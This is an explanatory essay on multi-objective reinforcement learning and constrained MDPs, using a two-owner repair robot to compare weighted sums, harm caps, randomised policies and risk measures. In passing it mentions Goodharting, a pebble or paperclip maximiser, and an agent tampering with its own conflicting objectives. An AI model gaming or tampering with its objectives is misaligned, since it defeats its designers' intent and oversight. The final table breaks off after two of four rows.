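# Avoiding shared harm while pursuing individual gains in systems with several objectives

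## What does it mean to avoid a shared harm while pursuing individual gains?

A system with several objectives often faces choices where its objectives conflict over what to gain but share an outcome to avoid. Suppose two people own a building together and hire one repair robot. Each wants the robot to start on their own half, and neither wants it to burst a water main. The burst main is a *shared harm*, an outcome that is bad for all, or nearly all, of the objectives or parties involved. A head start on one half is an *individual gain*, meaning that more of it is better for one objective or party, whether or not it matters to the others. Engineers face this problem when they train machines, and moral philosophers face it when they ask whether preventing harm should come before doing good.

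*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes the operator of a dam at the outlet of a lake. Farmers downstream need the operator to store water in winter and spring and release it in the irrigation season. People on the shore want the lake to stay within a certain range, and the operator must also consider hydropower and navigation. All of these users want to avoid a flood, but a fuller lake makes one more likely, so part of the farmers' gain comes from running that shared risk.

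### How researchers write the problem down

The usual starting point is the *Markov decision process*, a model of step-by-step choice. At each step the system is in some state (where the robot stands, which valves are open) and takes an action. The world then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the present state and the action, and the system receives a numerical *reward*. An *objective* is the goal that the reward represents, such as finishing A's half of the building. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. It may leave the choice partly to chance, for example by opening a valve slowly nine times in ten.

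In *reinforcement learning*, a system finds a good policy by trial and error. It tries to maximise the *return*, the sum of the rewards over time, in which later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 now, 9 one step later and 8.1 two steps later. Since outcomes depend partly on chance, the value of a policy is its average (or "expected") return. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) warn in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* that if the designers get the reward wrong, the system may learn behaviour far from what they wanted.

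A *multi-objective Markov decision process* changes one component of this model: every step returns a list of rewards, one for each objective. A step in which the robot lays a metre of pipe for A, does nothing for B and spills a litre of water might return (1, 0, −1). The harm carries a minus sign so that more is better in every place. The value of a policy is then a list too:

V = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

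Here each r is the list of rewards from one step, and E stands for the average over chance.

A designer can rank any two policies if each is scored with a single number, but often cannot if each is scored with a list of values, one per objective, because one policy may do better on the first objective and worse on the second. Without such a conflict, the policies can still be compared by *Pareto dominance*. A policy with the list u dominates a policy with the list v if uᵢ ≥ vᵢ for every objective i and uⱼ > vⱼ for at least one objective j. A policy is *Pareto-optimal* if no other policy dominates it, and the Pareto-optimal policies together make up the *Pareto front*.

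Pareto optimality is a low bar. It rules out a policy that floods the cellar and benefits nobody, but it can allow one that gives everything to A and nothing to B. To choose a policy from the Pareto front, somebody has to supply what Hayes and colleagues call a utility function, a rule that turns a policy's scores on all the objectives into one number. Vamplew and colleagues distinguish two situations. If the rule is known and fixed, the system can learn the single policy that does best by it. If the rule is unknown or likely to change, the system can learn a set of policies, and the people concerned can pick one later. According to *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (2026), most designers still take the shortcut of a weighted sum. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends keeping separate scores for each objective because this makes trade-offs visible, such as those between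 safety and efficiency.

### One agent with several goals, or several parties

Two different problems fit this model. In one, a single agent or person has several goals. Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert, in *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, give the example of an agent that should make money and also avoid negative impacts on its environment. The goals may also belong to one person at different times, as when someone's present priorities conflict with those they will predictably have later. A shared harm in this setting is an outcome that sets back all of the goals, such as a robot wrecking its own arm and becoming unable to finish any of its jobs.

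In the other problem, the goals belong to different people. Vamplew and colleagues show that the same mathematics applies if each stakeholder has one place in the list of objectives. They also sketch a combined version, in which the list holds values such as safety or affordability, each stakeholder weighs those values in their own way, and a second rule combines the stakeholders' assessments. In 2024 they knew of no work that had built such an agent. Several systems may also act at once, each with its own objectives, and *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives* (2025) starts from the same kind of process.

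Conflicts between one person's objectives and conflicts between people can be formalized in the same way, but they differ morally. If I want my robot to be quick and quiet, less noise can compensate me for less speed, since I care about both. When the objectives belong to different people, A's gain does nothing for B unless A shares it, which raises questions of fairness and bargaining. Including many people is also difficult in practice. Vamplew and colleagues note that most existing algorithms are efficient only for a small number of objectives, and most of the research uses two to four. A well-known psychological theory of basic human values would need ten, and one objective for each resident of a city would mean far more. A harm that everybody shares needs only one objective however many parties there are, provided they agree on what the harm is.

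### Are harms easier to agree on than goods?

Bernard Gert, an American moral philosopher, based his account of morality on the claim that rational people agree on what counts as harm. The encyclopedia article *Value and Healthcare* quotes his 1998 definition: "In the absence of reasons, evils or harms are what all rational persons avoid". Goods are what no rational person gives up or avoids, also in the absence of reasons. Gert's five basic evils are death, pain, disability, loss of freedom and loss of pleasure. The definition is deliberately asymmetric in requiring everyone to avoid the evils without requiring them to pursue any particular good, so people can share the list of evils while leading very different lives.

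Gert drew ten moral rules from the five harms (Stratton-Lake, 2005, reviewing Gert's *Common Morality*). Five forbid inflicting the harms directly, such as by killing or causing pain. The other five forbid conduct that causes the same harms indirectly, such as deceiving people, cheating or breaking promises.

Karl Popper had made a similar political argument in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He wanted governments to find and fight the greatest and most urgent evils rather than work towards some ideal of the greatest good. He argued partly on practical grounds that people who are suffering can say so, and others would have to admit that they would not change places with them, while nobody can consult the inhabitants of a perfect society that does not exist yet. He also held that suffering makes a direct moral appeal for help, and that there is no comparable call to make a happy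 person happier.

The idea appears in Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), which distinguishes two conceptions of alignment, the task of making AI systems act in line with human values. Under the minimalist conception, designers should tie a system to some plausible scheme of human value and avoid unsafe outcomes. Under the maximalist conception, they should use the correct or best scheme for a whole society or the whole world. The minimalist conception requires much less agreement. Gabriel suggests that people who did not know their own place in society would probably accept a rule against actions that benefit nobody, and that most people, wherever they live, accept some protection from physical violence.

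He does not think this settles much, though. Rights against being harmed have wide support, but they only rule out certain actions and don't help decide which of the remaining goals to put first. Rights to positive goods would help more with that decision, but they have much less support in practice. A system could be perfectly safe on the minimalist view and still be far from what people want.

A more basic objection is that people also disagree about harm. Gabriel cites a survey by Jobin and colleagues (2019), who analysed 84 documents on AI ethics and found convergence on five principles, including non-maleficence, the principle of doing no harm. But they also found that the documents diverged substantially on what the principles meant, to whom they applied and how to implement them. The largest share of the documents came from private industry, and Africa, Central Asia and South and Central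 America were underrepresented, so even the agreement on wording may be less widely shared than it appears.

Philosophers do not agree on a definition either. Joel Feinberg, a philosopher of law, understood harm as a setback to a person's interests. A shopkeeper who loses her customers to a rival has suffered such a setback, though she may have suffered none of Gert's five evils. Philosophers also dispute whether harming people means leaving them worse off than they would otherwise have been. On that view, the size of a harm depends on the baseline for comparison. Some disagreements are about other people's private lives. Gabriel points out that many people have strong preferences about their neighbours' sexuality or private behaviour. People who feel injured by how their neighbours live will want it included in the list of harms.

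Gert's claim survives some of this criticism because it is more modest than it sounds. It applies only "in the absence of reasons", so a patient can rationally accept the pain of surgery to avoid death. Gert also granted that rational people rank the evils differently, though they agree that less pain is better than more, other things being equal. Pareto dominance requires only this kind of agreement, which is enough to rule out pointless harm but not to determine how much pain a given amount of freedom is worth. When there are several kinds of harm and people rank them differently, the harm is itself a list, and the problem of how to order its items returns. The case for a shared harm is therefore strong for a flood or a death and weak for an insult or a lost customer.

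### Alignment as a problem with several objectives

In *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem* (2018), the Australian computer scientist Peter Vamplew and colleagues start from the legal, ethical and safety frameworks that people had proposed for keeping AI systems beneficial. These frameworks differ a great deal, but each requires a decision-maker to consider several factors that can conflict. The paper argues that designers can express the frameworks as utility functions, but that the usual approach of maximising the expected value of one number gives too little support for such decisions. It proposes keeping the utilities as a list and choosing between actions with a rule that need not be a plain weighted sum.

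Smith and colleagues give another reason for using several objectives, which is that each can check the others. A system that optimizes one measure very hard tends to find ways of scoring well that its designers never wanted, a failure known as Goodharting. For example, an agent that pursued only human happiness might lock everyone in a comfortable cage, but an objective for human autonomy would count against that plan.

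A reader commenting on Smith and colleagues' essay argued that such a system still has one objective, only a complicated one. If V is the list and S is the rule that turns it into a number, then the system is maximising S(V). I think this is logically right, but the same reader added that treating the objective as a single number loses people's ability to inspect the list and to change the rule while the system is running.

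Hayes and colleagues use a robot that smashes a vase to illustrate what is lost when objectives are combined into a single number. Such a robot can explain that it did not swerve because swerving would have lowered the value by 3.451. With separate objectives, the explanation can be that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of hitting the family dog by 0.5%. The owner can then dispute either that estimate or the priority given to the dog's safety over the vase.

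Vamplew and colleagues stress that the rule applies to the totals the agent accumulates and, in general, can't be applied to each step's reward separately. Suppose a rule allows up to 6 units of harm in all. Whether one more unit matters depends on how many came before, and no single step's reward contains that information. A designer can fix this by including the running total in the state, but the agent then has a larger problem to solve.

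Smith and colleagues favour the list, but they admit that adding objectives exponentially increases the ways they can combine, so the agent's behaviour may become no easier to predict. They also raise the problem of calibration, since an objective that the designers measure on a much larger scale than the others can outweigh them.

### Three options for one robot

In a small example, the robot works for A and B, who share the building, and it has three options. The harm is damage to the building, which both consider bad.

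| Option | Gain for A | Gain for B | Total gain | Shared harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful | 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Fast | 9 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

Moving from Wait to Careful adds 4 to the total gain and 5 to the harm. Moving from Careful to Fast adds another 6 to the gain and 5 to the harm. Any move that improves one column worsens the other, so no option dominates another and all three are Pareto-optimal. This is still true when A's and B's gains are in separate columns. Going by their own gains alone, A would pick Fast and B would pick Careful, while an insurer who had to pay for the damage would pick Wait. The table doesn't specify how much gain would offset a unit of harm, so it can't determine which option to choose.

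Careful is unbeaten on total gain and harm only if the robot must choose one option outright. Tossing a coin between Wait and Fast gives an average total gain of 5 and an average harm of 5, while Careful gives a gain of 4 for the same harm. Hayes and colleagues note that random policies can be strictly better than fixed ones in problems with several objectives, but also that people may refuse them, as patients would probably object to a random choice of medicine. Here, the coin toss also means that the building takes the full 10 units of damage half the time. B's average gain falls to 0.5, and no mixture of Wait and Fast can raise it above 1, whereas Careful guarantees B a gain of 2.

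If A and B rule out the coin, they still need another rule. The main candidates are to combine gains and harms into one weighted score, to cap the harm and maximise the gain within that cap, to give avoiding harm strict priority, to weigh losses more heavily than gains, or to give priority to whichever party or objective does worst.

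## Why not add the objectives into one score?

The simplest rule that A and B could give their robot is a weighted sum. The designer multiplies the value of each objective by a weight and adds up the results, a method known as *linear scalarisation*:

S(V) = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + wₖVₖ

Here V is the list of a policy's values, k is the number of objectives and each w is a weight. For the robot, the score can be the total gain minus w times the shared harm. At w = 0.5, one unit of harm cancels half a unit of gain.

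The method is popular because it is easy. Vamplew and colleagues explain that a weighted sum turns the problem into an equivalent one with a single reward, which ordinary reinforcement learning can handle. In an essay for the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley describe a typical use in which a simulated robot loses one point at every time step, to make it hurry, and further points for hitting a wall or stepping in a puddle.

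Applied to the three options, the rule gives these scores:

| Weight on harm (w) | Wait | Careful | Fast | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 5 | Fast |
| 0.9 | 0 | −0.5 | 1 | Fast |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | Wait or Fast |
| 1.1 | 0 | −1.5 | −1 | Wait |
| 1.5 | 0 | −3.5 | −5 | Wait |

No value of w gives Careful the highest score. It beats Wait only if 4 − 5w is above 0, which requires w to be below 0.8, and it beats Fast only if 4 − 5w is above 10 − 10w, which requires w to be above 1.2. A designer who slowly raises w in the hope of moderate behaviour will see the robot do 10 units of damage until w reaches 1, and then stop working.

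### Why no weight selects Careful

At every weight w, either Wait or Fast beats Careful by at least 1. A coin toss between Wait and Fast has an average gain of 5 and an average harm of 5, so it scores 5 − 5w, which is 1 more than Careful's 4 − 5w. The coin toss's score is the average of the scores for Wait and Fast, so at least one of them must score as high as the coin toss or higher.

A graph with harm along the bottom and total gain up the side shows the same thing. Careful lies just below the middle of the straight line between Wait and Fast. A weighted sum with positive weights can select an option only if no mixture of the other options does better on one objective without doing worse on another. Such options form the *convex* part of the Pareto front, where it bulges outwards. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) point out in *Scalar reward is not enough* that no linear weighting favours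 the solutions where the front dents inwards, even though they are Pareto-optimal.

Whether a front has dents depends on how gain grows with harm. In the example, the first 5 units of harm add 4 units of gain and the next 5 add 6. If Careful had a gain of 6 instead, the first 5 units of harm would add more gain than the next 5, and any weight between 0.8 and 1.2 would select Careful. Moderate options tend to lie in a dent when most of the gain comes only after the system has done considerable harm.

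The result also depends on which objectives the designer adds up beforehand. The calculation above counts a unit of gain for A the same as a unit for B. If B's gain counts three times as much as A's, Careful is worth 8 and Fast 12, and every w between 0.8 and 1.6 selects Careful. The extra weight on B helps Careful because no other option gives B more than 1. The owners can therefore get Careful from a weighted sum only by favouring B, which A may not accept.

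Even when suitable weights exist, finding them can be laborious, since a small change in a weight may change behaviour a lot or not at all. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley report that on some problems in their experiments on avoiding side effects, agents with a single reward took much more time and effort to tune than agents with several.

### Scoring the average, or averaging the scores

The coin toss matches Careful on average harm and beats it on average gain, so a designer might argue that Careful deserves to lose. But any single run of the coin toss does either 10 units of harm or none.

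Suppose A and B mind one big accident more than several small ones, and they score an outcome as its gain minus a tenth of the square of its harm. Wait scores 0, Careful scores 4 − 2.5 = 1.5, and Fast scores 10 − 10 = 0. The owners can evaluate the coin toss in two ways. If they score its average outcome, they get 5 − 2.5 = 2.5, which is higher than Careful's score. If they score each outcome and then take the average, they get (0 + 0) / 2 = 0, which is lower than Careful's score.

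*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) calls these methods "outer" and "inner" multi-objective reinforcement learning, depending on whether the scoring rule S is outside or inside the average E. If G is the list of returns from one run, outer scoring uses S(E[G]) and inner scoring uses E[S(G)].

An insurer with a thousand such buildings can reasonably use the average outcome, because the total damage will be close to 5,000 units whether the robots are careful or toss independent coins. A and B have only one building. If the robot runs once and the main bursts, their cellar is damaged however well other runs might have gone, so inner scoring fits their situation better.

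A weighted sum gives the same result whether we score each outcome and then average, or average the outcomes and then score. At w = 0.9 the coin toss scores 0.5 either way, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. This makes linear scoring convenient to compute, but it also means that a steady small harm gets the same score as a rare large one whenever their averages are equal. A rule that penalises large losses disproportionately must be nonlinear, like the square used here.

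### The dispute over a single reward

Some researchers hold that a single number is enough to express any goal. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed the *reward hypothesis*, the idea that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of one reward signal. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley report that Sutton told them after a talk in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

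Silver, Singh and colleagues, including Sutton, went further in *Reward is enough* (2021), proposing that intelligence and all its abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. In one of their examples, an agent earns a point for every round pebble it collects. To do this very well, it might have to learn about tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help and even found a company. They accept that an agent can have several objectives, but argue that a single reward can represent "weighted combinations of objectives", as well as attitudes to risk. They also prefer a general method to specialised ones, reasoning that a solution to the general problem covers the special cases.

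Vamplew, Smith and colleagues reverse the last argument. A single reward is a list of length one, so a method for lists also covers single rewards, but the reverse is not true. They also object that weighted combinations miss the options in the dents. The pebble collector alarms them because it closely resembles the paperclip maximiser, a well-known thought experiment in which a very capable machine uses up everything on Earth to make paperclips.

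The critics' other main argument comes from biology. Evolution selects for reproduction, but the animals it has produced have separate drives, such as hunger, thirst and the need for company. Pain calls for an immediate response, whereas hunger can wait for hours or days. Part of the human brain may weigh these drives on something like a common scale, but the weights change with the situation, so food counts for more when someone is hungry. This is mixed evidence against *Reward is enough*, since a defender can answer that a single criterion, reproduction, gave rise to all of these drives. The critics concede that an artificial agent might likewise develop several objectives while maximising one reward, but they think it more practical for designers to build them in.

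The two sides are partly answering different questions. *Reward is enough* is about what could produce intelligent behaviour, and a robot rewarded only for collecting pebbles might well become an expert on floods. But what matters for A and B is whether it would avoid causing one. The critics have the better case on that question, though most of it is argument rather than experiment.

### When one number is enough

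Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, tried to replace the dispute with a theorem. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between *prospects*, meaning courses of events or gambles over them. They then prove that a single reward can represent the goal if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms:

- Completeness: of any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good. Having no view is ruled out.
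- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Independence: if X is better than Y, then a gamble between X and Z is better than a gamble between Y and Z at the same odds.
- Continuity: if Y ranks between X and Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y. Giving the avoidance of harm strict priority breaks this axiom, and Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, build on a theorem by Hausner about what remains without it.
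- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two futures multiplies the difference in value between them by a fixed factor, which depends only on that step.

The first four axioms are those of von Neumann and Morgenstern, the standard foundation of expected utility theory. They already guarantee a single number for every whole history, and the reward for a step can then be the amount by which that step raises the number. But an agent might have to remember everything that has happened to calculate that reward, and the fifth axiom ensures that it needs only the latest step.

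Bowling and colleagues apply their result to an autonomous taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. The theorem allows a designer to give the taxi a single reward if the desired trade-offs satisfy the axioms. Some natural rules violate them, such as a limit on average harm. Suppose A and B want the highest average gain among the policies whose average harm is at most 5. They prefer Careful to Fast, because Fast breaks the limit. An even chance of Careful or Wait averages a gain of 2 and a harm of 2.5, while an even chance of Fast or Wait averages a gain of 5 and a harm of 5. Both mixtures stay within the limit and the one with Fast has the higher gain, so the owners now prefer it, a reversal that the independence axiom forbids.

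It is debatable whether this discredits the rule or the axiom. A defender of independence can say that if Fast is worse than Careful, it cannot become better because a coin might have come up the other way. A defender of the limit can say that it always applied to the whole policy, so the odds of Fast matter. Bowling and colleagues claim only to have specified what the reward hypothesis requires, not to have confirmed or refuted it. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) treats the hypothesis as settled by those requirements. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) stresses a drawback: a designer who writes down a reward can no longer represent goals that are incomparable or share no common measure. If A and B think that no amount of repair work can be weighed against an injury to a tenant, a single reward misrepresents what they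 want.

### Goals that a step-by-step reward cannot express

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, ask which goals can be expressed by the usual kind of reward, which is *scalar* (a single number) and *Markovian* (dependent only on the present state and action). The answer depends on what it means to express a goal. If the goal is a single policy that always takes the same action in the same state, such a reward always exists. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) constructs one by assigning +1 when the agent does what the policy prescribes and −1 otherwise.

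So there is a reward that makes the robot choose Careful, but someone has to know beforehand that Careful is the right answer, and the reward treats Wait and Fast as equally bad. Skalse and Abate think a reward should do more than pick out the best policy, because training in a complicated environment rarely finds it. They therefore require the reward to rank all policies in the same order as the goal does, including the imperfect ones that training might produce.

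Their first theorem shows that, by this standard, a scalar Markovian reward can express a goal built from several objectives only if the goal is a weighted sum of them. Apart from degenerate cases, this excludes strict priority, maximising the worst-off objective, counting how many objectives reach a set level, and maximising one objective while keeping another above a limit. The reason is again that a single step's reward does not record the totals so far. An agent needs those totals to keep the lower of two as high as possible, for example.

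Skalse and Abate compare the theorem to one that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 about groups of people. Suppose each member ranks gambles by expected utility, and so does the group as a whole. Suppose also that two gambles are equally good for the group whenever they are equally good for every member. Then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Any rule for A and B other than a weighted sum of their utilities therefore violates at least one of these assumptions.

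Their second theorem concerns risk. Someone might prefer a guaranteed reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists describe this preference with a curved utility function, in which each extra unit is worth less than the one before. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markovian reward, meaning one that depends only on the present step, can reproduce such a curve over all possible courses of events, provided the discount factor is at least 0.5, as it almost always is in practice. This conflicts with the claim in *Reward is enough* that a scalar reward can represent aversion to risk, at least if the reward must be Markovian.

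An exception is environments where different sequences of events never lead to the same state. The robot's single choice is like this, so the designer could reward it with the squared-harm score of whichever option it picks. In a longer job, the designer would have to know the environment in detail, and the same reward would produce different behaviour in another environment. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley discuss another workaround, which is to keep the totals outside the agent and give no reward until the job is over. An agent that has taken a thousand steps then gets a single number at the end and has to work out which of the steps burst the pipe.

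Skalse and Abate also examine goals about what an agent *could* do. A and B might want the robot to always be able to reach the shut-off valve, even if it never goes there. In any one known building, a designer can penalise the positions from which the robot can't reach the valve, but no ordinary reward expresses this goal for every building.

Richer ways of stating goals also have limits. Subramani and colleagues compared 17 of them and proved, for each of the 289 ordered pairs, whether one can express everything the other can. For example, outer scoring can express the goal of giving an event at least a 50% chance of happening, with no value placed on raising that chance further. Inner scoring cannot, because any bonus for the event also rewards raising its chance above 50%. With enough separate rewards, outer scoring can represent any numerical score that depends on how likely each course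 of events is, including every inner score. But this may take one reward for every combination of a state, an action and a next state, or 40,000 rewards in a small world with 100 states and 4 actions.

They conclude that none of the 17 methods is both the most expressive and easy to optimise with current techniques. They compare the methods only on policies that ignore the past, and they do not measure how hard each method is to use. They also leave open whether the goals that break the axioms are reasonable.

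### Is any rule a single objective anyway?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected in a comment on the essay by Smith and colleagues that a system with several goals is simply maximising one complicated score, S(V). This must be true for a short menu of options, because whatever rule A and B adopt, they can rank the three options and number them, and the robot will maximise the number. But it is not always true for strict priority. Subramani and colleagues point out that when harms and gains vary continuously, there are priority orderings that no assignment of ordinary numbers can reproduce, so no suitable S exists. Even where S exists, it may score only a completed run or a whole policy, in a way that no sum of step-by-step rewards can match. Byrnes's point therefore supports the reward hypothesis less than it seems to.

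Smith and colleagues replied that whether to call the system single-objective depends on when the objectives are combined. They accept the term if the designer merges the objectives into one reward before training. In their own work, the agent learns a separate value for each objective and combines the values only when it chooses an action. This keeps the two advantages Byrnes had granted: people can inspect the separate values, and the rule for combining them can change during a run. Byrnes compared changing the rule to appetite, since a plan that involves eating gains points when a person is hungry and loses them when the person is nauseous.

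Suppose the robot learns with w = 0.9 and keeps only the final scores of 0, −0.5 and 1. If a tenant then moves in below and the owners raise w to 1.1, those scores are useless because they don't separate gain from harm. The robot has to learn again, and it will keep choosing Fast until it has. If it had kept the pairs (0, 0), (4, 5) and (10, 10), it could recalculate at once and switch to Wait. Vamplew and colleagues describe a working system of this kind, built by Harland and others in 2023. It learns a set of policies in advance and watches how a person reacts to each action. If the person seems displeased, it apologises, revises its estimate of what they want and switches to another policy.

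Learning with several rewards is more flexible, but Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley acknowledge that it generally takes more computation. Smith and colleagues also worry that an agent whose objectives conflict badly might have a reason to tamper with some of them.

Keeping the list also doesn't solve the problem of the dent in the front. A robot that stores all three pairs but still picks the option with the highest total gain minus w times harm will switch between Fast and Wait when the owners move w past 1, and will never choose Careful.

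## What happens when the harm is capped and the gains are maximised?

A and B may find it easier to agree on how much damage they can accept than on what a unit of damage is worth. Suppose they settle on 6 units. The robot should then produce as much gain as it can without going over that limit. Researchers call such a limit a *constraint*, and the usual model for it is the *constrained Markov decision process*. Every step returns a reward and, separately, one or more costs. With a single cost and a cap d, the task is to

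maximise E[total gain] subject to E[total harm] ≤ d

According to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), Eitan Altman's 1999 work is foundational. Altman showed that when the numbers of states and actions are finite, there is a best policy that is *stationary*, meaning it follows the same rule at every time step, though it may have to choose some actions at random. If the designers know exactly how the world responds to each action and the problem is small, they can compute this policy by linear programming, a standard method for maximising a sum within linear limits. A robot that has to learn by trial and error usually needs another method, and the most common one subtracts a penalty for harm from the gains.

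### Adjusting the price until the cap holds

For a policy with average gain G and average harm H, the *Lagrangian* with a cap of 6 is

L = G − λ(H − 6)

The *Lagrange multiplier* λ is a price per unit of harm. The score L falls by λ for each unit of harm above the cap and rises by λ for each unit below it. Training then goes as follows:

1. Set the price to 0.
2. Let the robot look for the policy with the highest score at the current price.
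3. Measure the harm. If it is above the cap, raise the price in proportion to the excess. If it is below, lower the price in proportion to the room left, though never below 0.
4. Go back to step 2.

Suppose the price moves by 0.1 for each unit of excess or room. The robot starts with Fast, because the price of harm is still zero. Fast does 4 units more harm than the cap allows, so the price rises to 0.4, and two more rounds of Fast take it to 1.2. Wait now scores highest and leaves 6 units of room, so the price drops to 0.6. From then on the price moves above and below 1, and the robot chooses Fast in three rounds out of five and Wait in the other two. Over many rounds, it averages a gain of 6 and a harm of 6 per round.

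No policy that keeps to the cap has a higher average gain. At a price of 1, Wait and Fast both score 6, Careful scores 5, and mixtures fall in between. A policy that keeps to the cap has a gain no higher than its score, so its gain is at most 6. Other prices give looser bounds, such as 8 at a price of 0.5 and 9 at a price of 1.5. The *duality gap* is the difference between the lowest of these bounds and the best gain within the cap. Here it is zero, and *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that it is zero for constrained problems in general under *Slater's condition*, which requires some policy that stays strictly below every cap.

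The result is useful because it simplifies the search for the best policy. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) points out that once the penalty for harm is set, this search is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem that existing algorithms can handle. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concludes that a capped problem is no harder than an ordinary one, apart from the relatively simple task of finding the right penalty.

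The right penalty on harm does not determine the right policy, though. At a penalty of 1 per unit of harm, the robot scores 6 by always choosing Fast, by always waiting, or by mixing the two in any proportion. A designer who stops the training and keeps the latest policy gets either a robot that does 10 units of harm or one that always waits. To get the best capped policy, the designer has to average the policies from all the rounds.

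### Why the best policy gambles

With a cap of 6 on average harm, the best policy is to choose Fast 60% of the time and Wait 40% of the time. It never chooses Careful, which has a gain of only 4. Mixing Careful with as much Fast as the cap allows, one time in five, raises the gain only to 5.2. Careful loses for the same reason as under a weighted sum. If A and B forbid the robot from randomising, Careful becomes the best option within the cap, but no penalty on harm would make the robot choose it. The lowest bound is still 6 while the best gain is 4, so the duality gap is now 2.

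Randomising helps because Fast exceeds the cap and Wait leaves it unused. A limited amount is enough. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that with K caps on long-run average costs, a system never needs to randomise in more than K states. For discounted rewards, *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* finds that M caps require at most M more actions than a policy without randomisation would use. The robot has one cap and uses one extra action.

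The system can also toss the coin once at the start and follow a fixed policy for the rest of the run. Altman computes policies of this type by linear programming in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*. In some problems the system needs no coin. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) shows that when states and actions vary continuously, policies without randomisation can also have a zero duality gap. An intuitive explanation is that small differences between situations can replace the coin. For example, a robot with a precise thermometer could work fast at the readings that occur 60% of the time, and the building would flood just as often as it would with the coin.

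Under an average cap, the best action in a given state can also depend on where the robot might have started. Suppose half of its jobs are in an empty shed where it can do no damage. If the cap covers all jobs together, the robot can choose Fast every time it works in the building, and the average harm is only 5. If every job is in the building, it can choose Fast only 60% of the time. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the shed would not affect the best action in the building.

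### What exactly the cap limits

The gambling robot keeps harm within the cap of 6 units only on average. It does 10 units of harm in six runs out of ten and none in the rest. Because there is only one building, A and B may care more about the single run than about the average.

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) demonstrates the problem with a very small model. An agent can go left any number of times, receiving one unit of reward and one of damage each time, and then go right to stop. If its total damage must be at most 5 in every run, the best policy goes left exactly five times. If only the expected damage must be at most 5, the paper's optimal policy goes left with probability 5/6 at every turn. Both policies earn 5 on average, but under the second, one run in six does no damage and about 16% of runs do 10 units or more.

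A limit on the total in every run is called an *almost sure* constraint. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines it as keeping the total cost under the threshold with probability 1. For the robot, a cap of 6 in every run rules out Fast, leaving Careful as the best remaining option. For longer jobs, *Saute RL* (2022) adds the remaining safety budget to the state and makes the cost infinite once the agent exceeds that budget. In practice, a large number has to replace infinity, which usually works well but can fail in some settings.

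The drawback of an almost sure constraint is that it rules out any action that could exceed the cap, however unlikely that is. If Careful had one chance in a thousand of bursting the main, only Wait would satisfy the cap, and the owners would give up all their gain to avoid that risk.

They could instead limit the probability of a bad run. If harm may exceed 6 in at most 10% of runs, the robot should choose Fast 10% of the time and Careful otherwise. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a limit of this kind, requiring a system to stay within a set of safe states for the whole run with at least a given probability. A suitable cap on an average cost can guarantee this, but it can also rule out policies that meet the probability limit. Suppose the designer counts the steps during which the cellar is flooded. If the average count is at most 0.1, then at most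 10% of runs have a flood, since every flooded run has a count of at least 1. But a policy that floods the cellar for ten steps in 5% of runs would meet the 10% limit and still fail the cap, because its average count is 0.5. Probability caps are also harder to work with. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the resulting optimisation problem as non-convex and still challenging to solve.

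A more serious weakness is that a probability cap ignores how bad the bad runs are. The robot could choose Fast one time in ten even if Fast did a thousand units of harm. *Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, corrects this by averaging the harm over the worst share of runs, such as the worst tenth. If that average is capped at 6, the robot should choose Fast 2% of the time and Careful 98%. Out of every hundred runs, the worst ten are then 2 with 10 units of harm and 8 with 5 units, which average 6.

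*Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs* (Rigter, Duckworth and colleagues, 2022) describes the same quantity in terms of an adversary who can multiply the probability of any outcome by up to a fixed factor. For the worst tenth, the factor is 10, so the adversary could raise the 2% chance of Fast to 20%, and the average harm would again be 6. Rigter and colleagues also note that the policy with the lowest CVaR may depend on the history of the run. A system that has had a lucky start may be able to take more risk, because the run can no longer end up among the worst.

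The four caps compare as follows when coin tosses are allowed:

| Cap on harm | Best policy | Average gain | Average harm | Chance of 10 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average at most 6 | Fast 60%, Wait 40% | 6 | 6 | 60% |
| Above 6 in at most 10% of runs | Fast 10%, Careful 90% | 4.6 | 5.5 | 10% |
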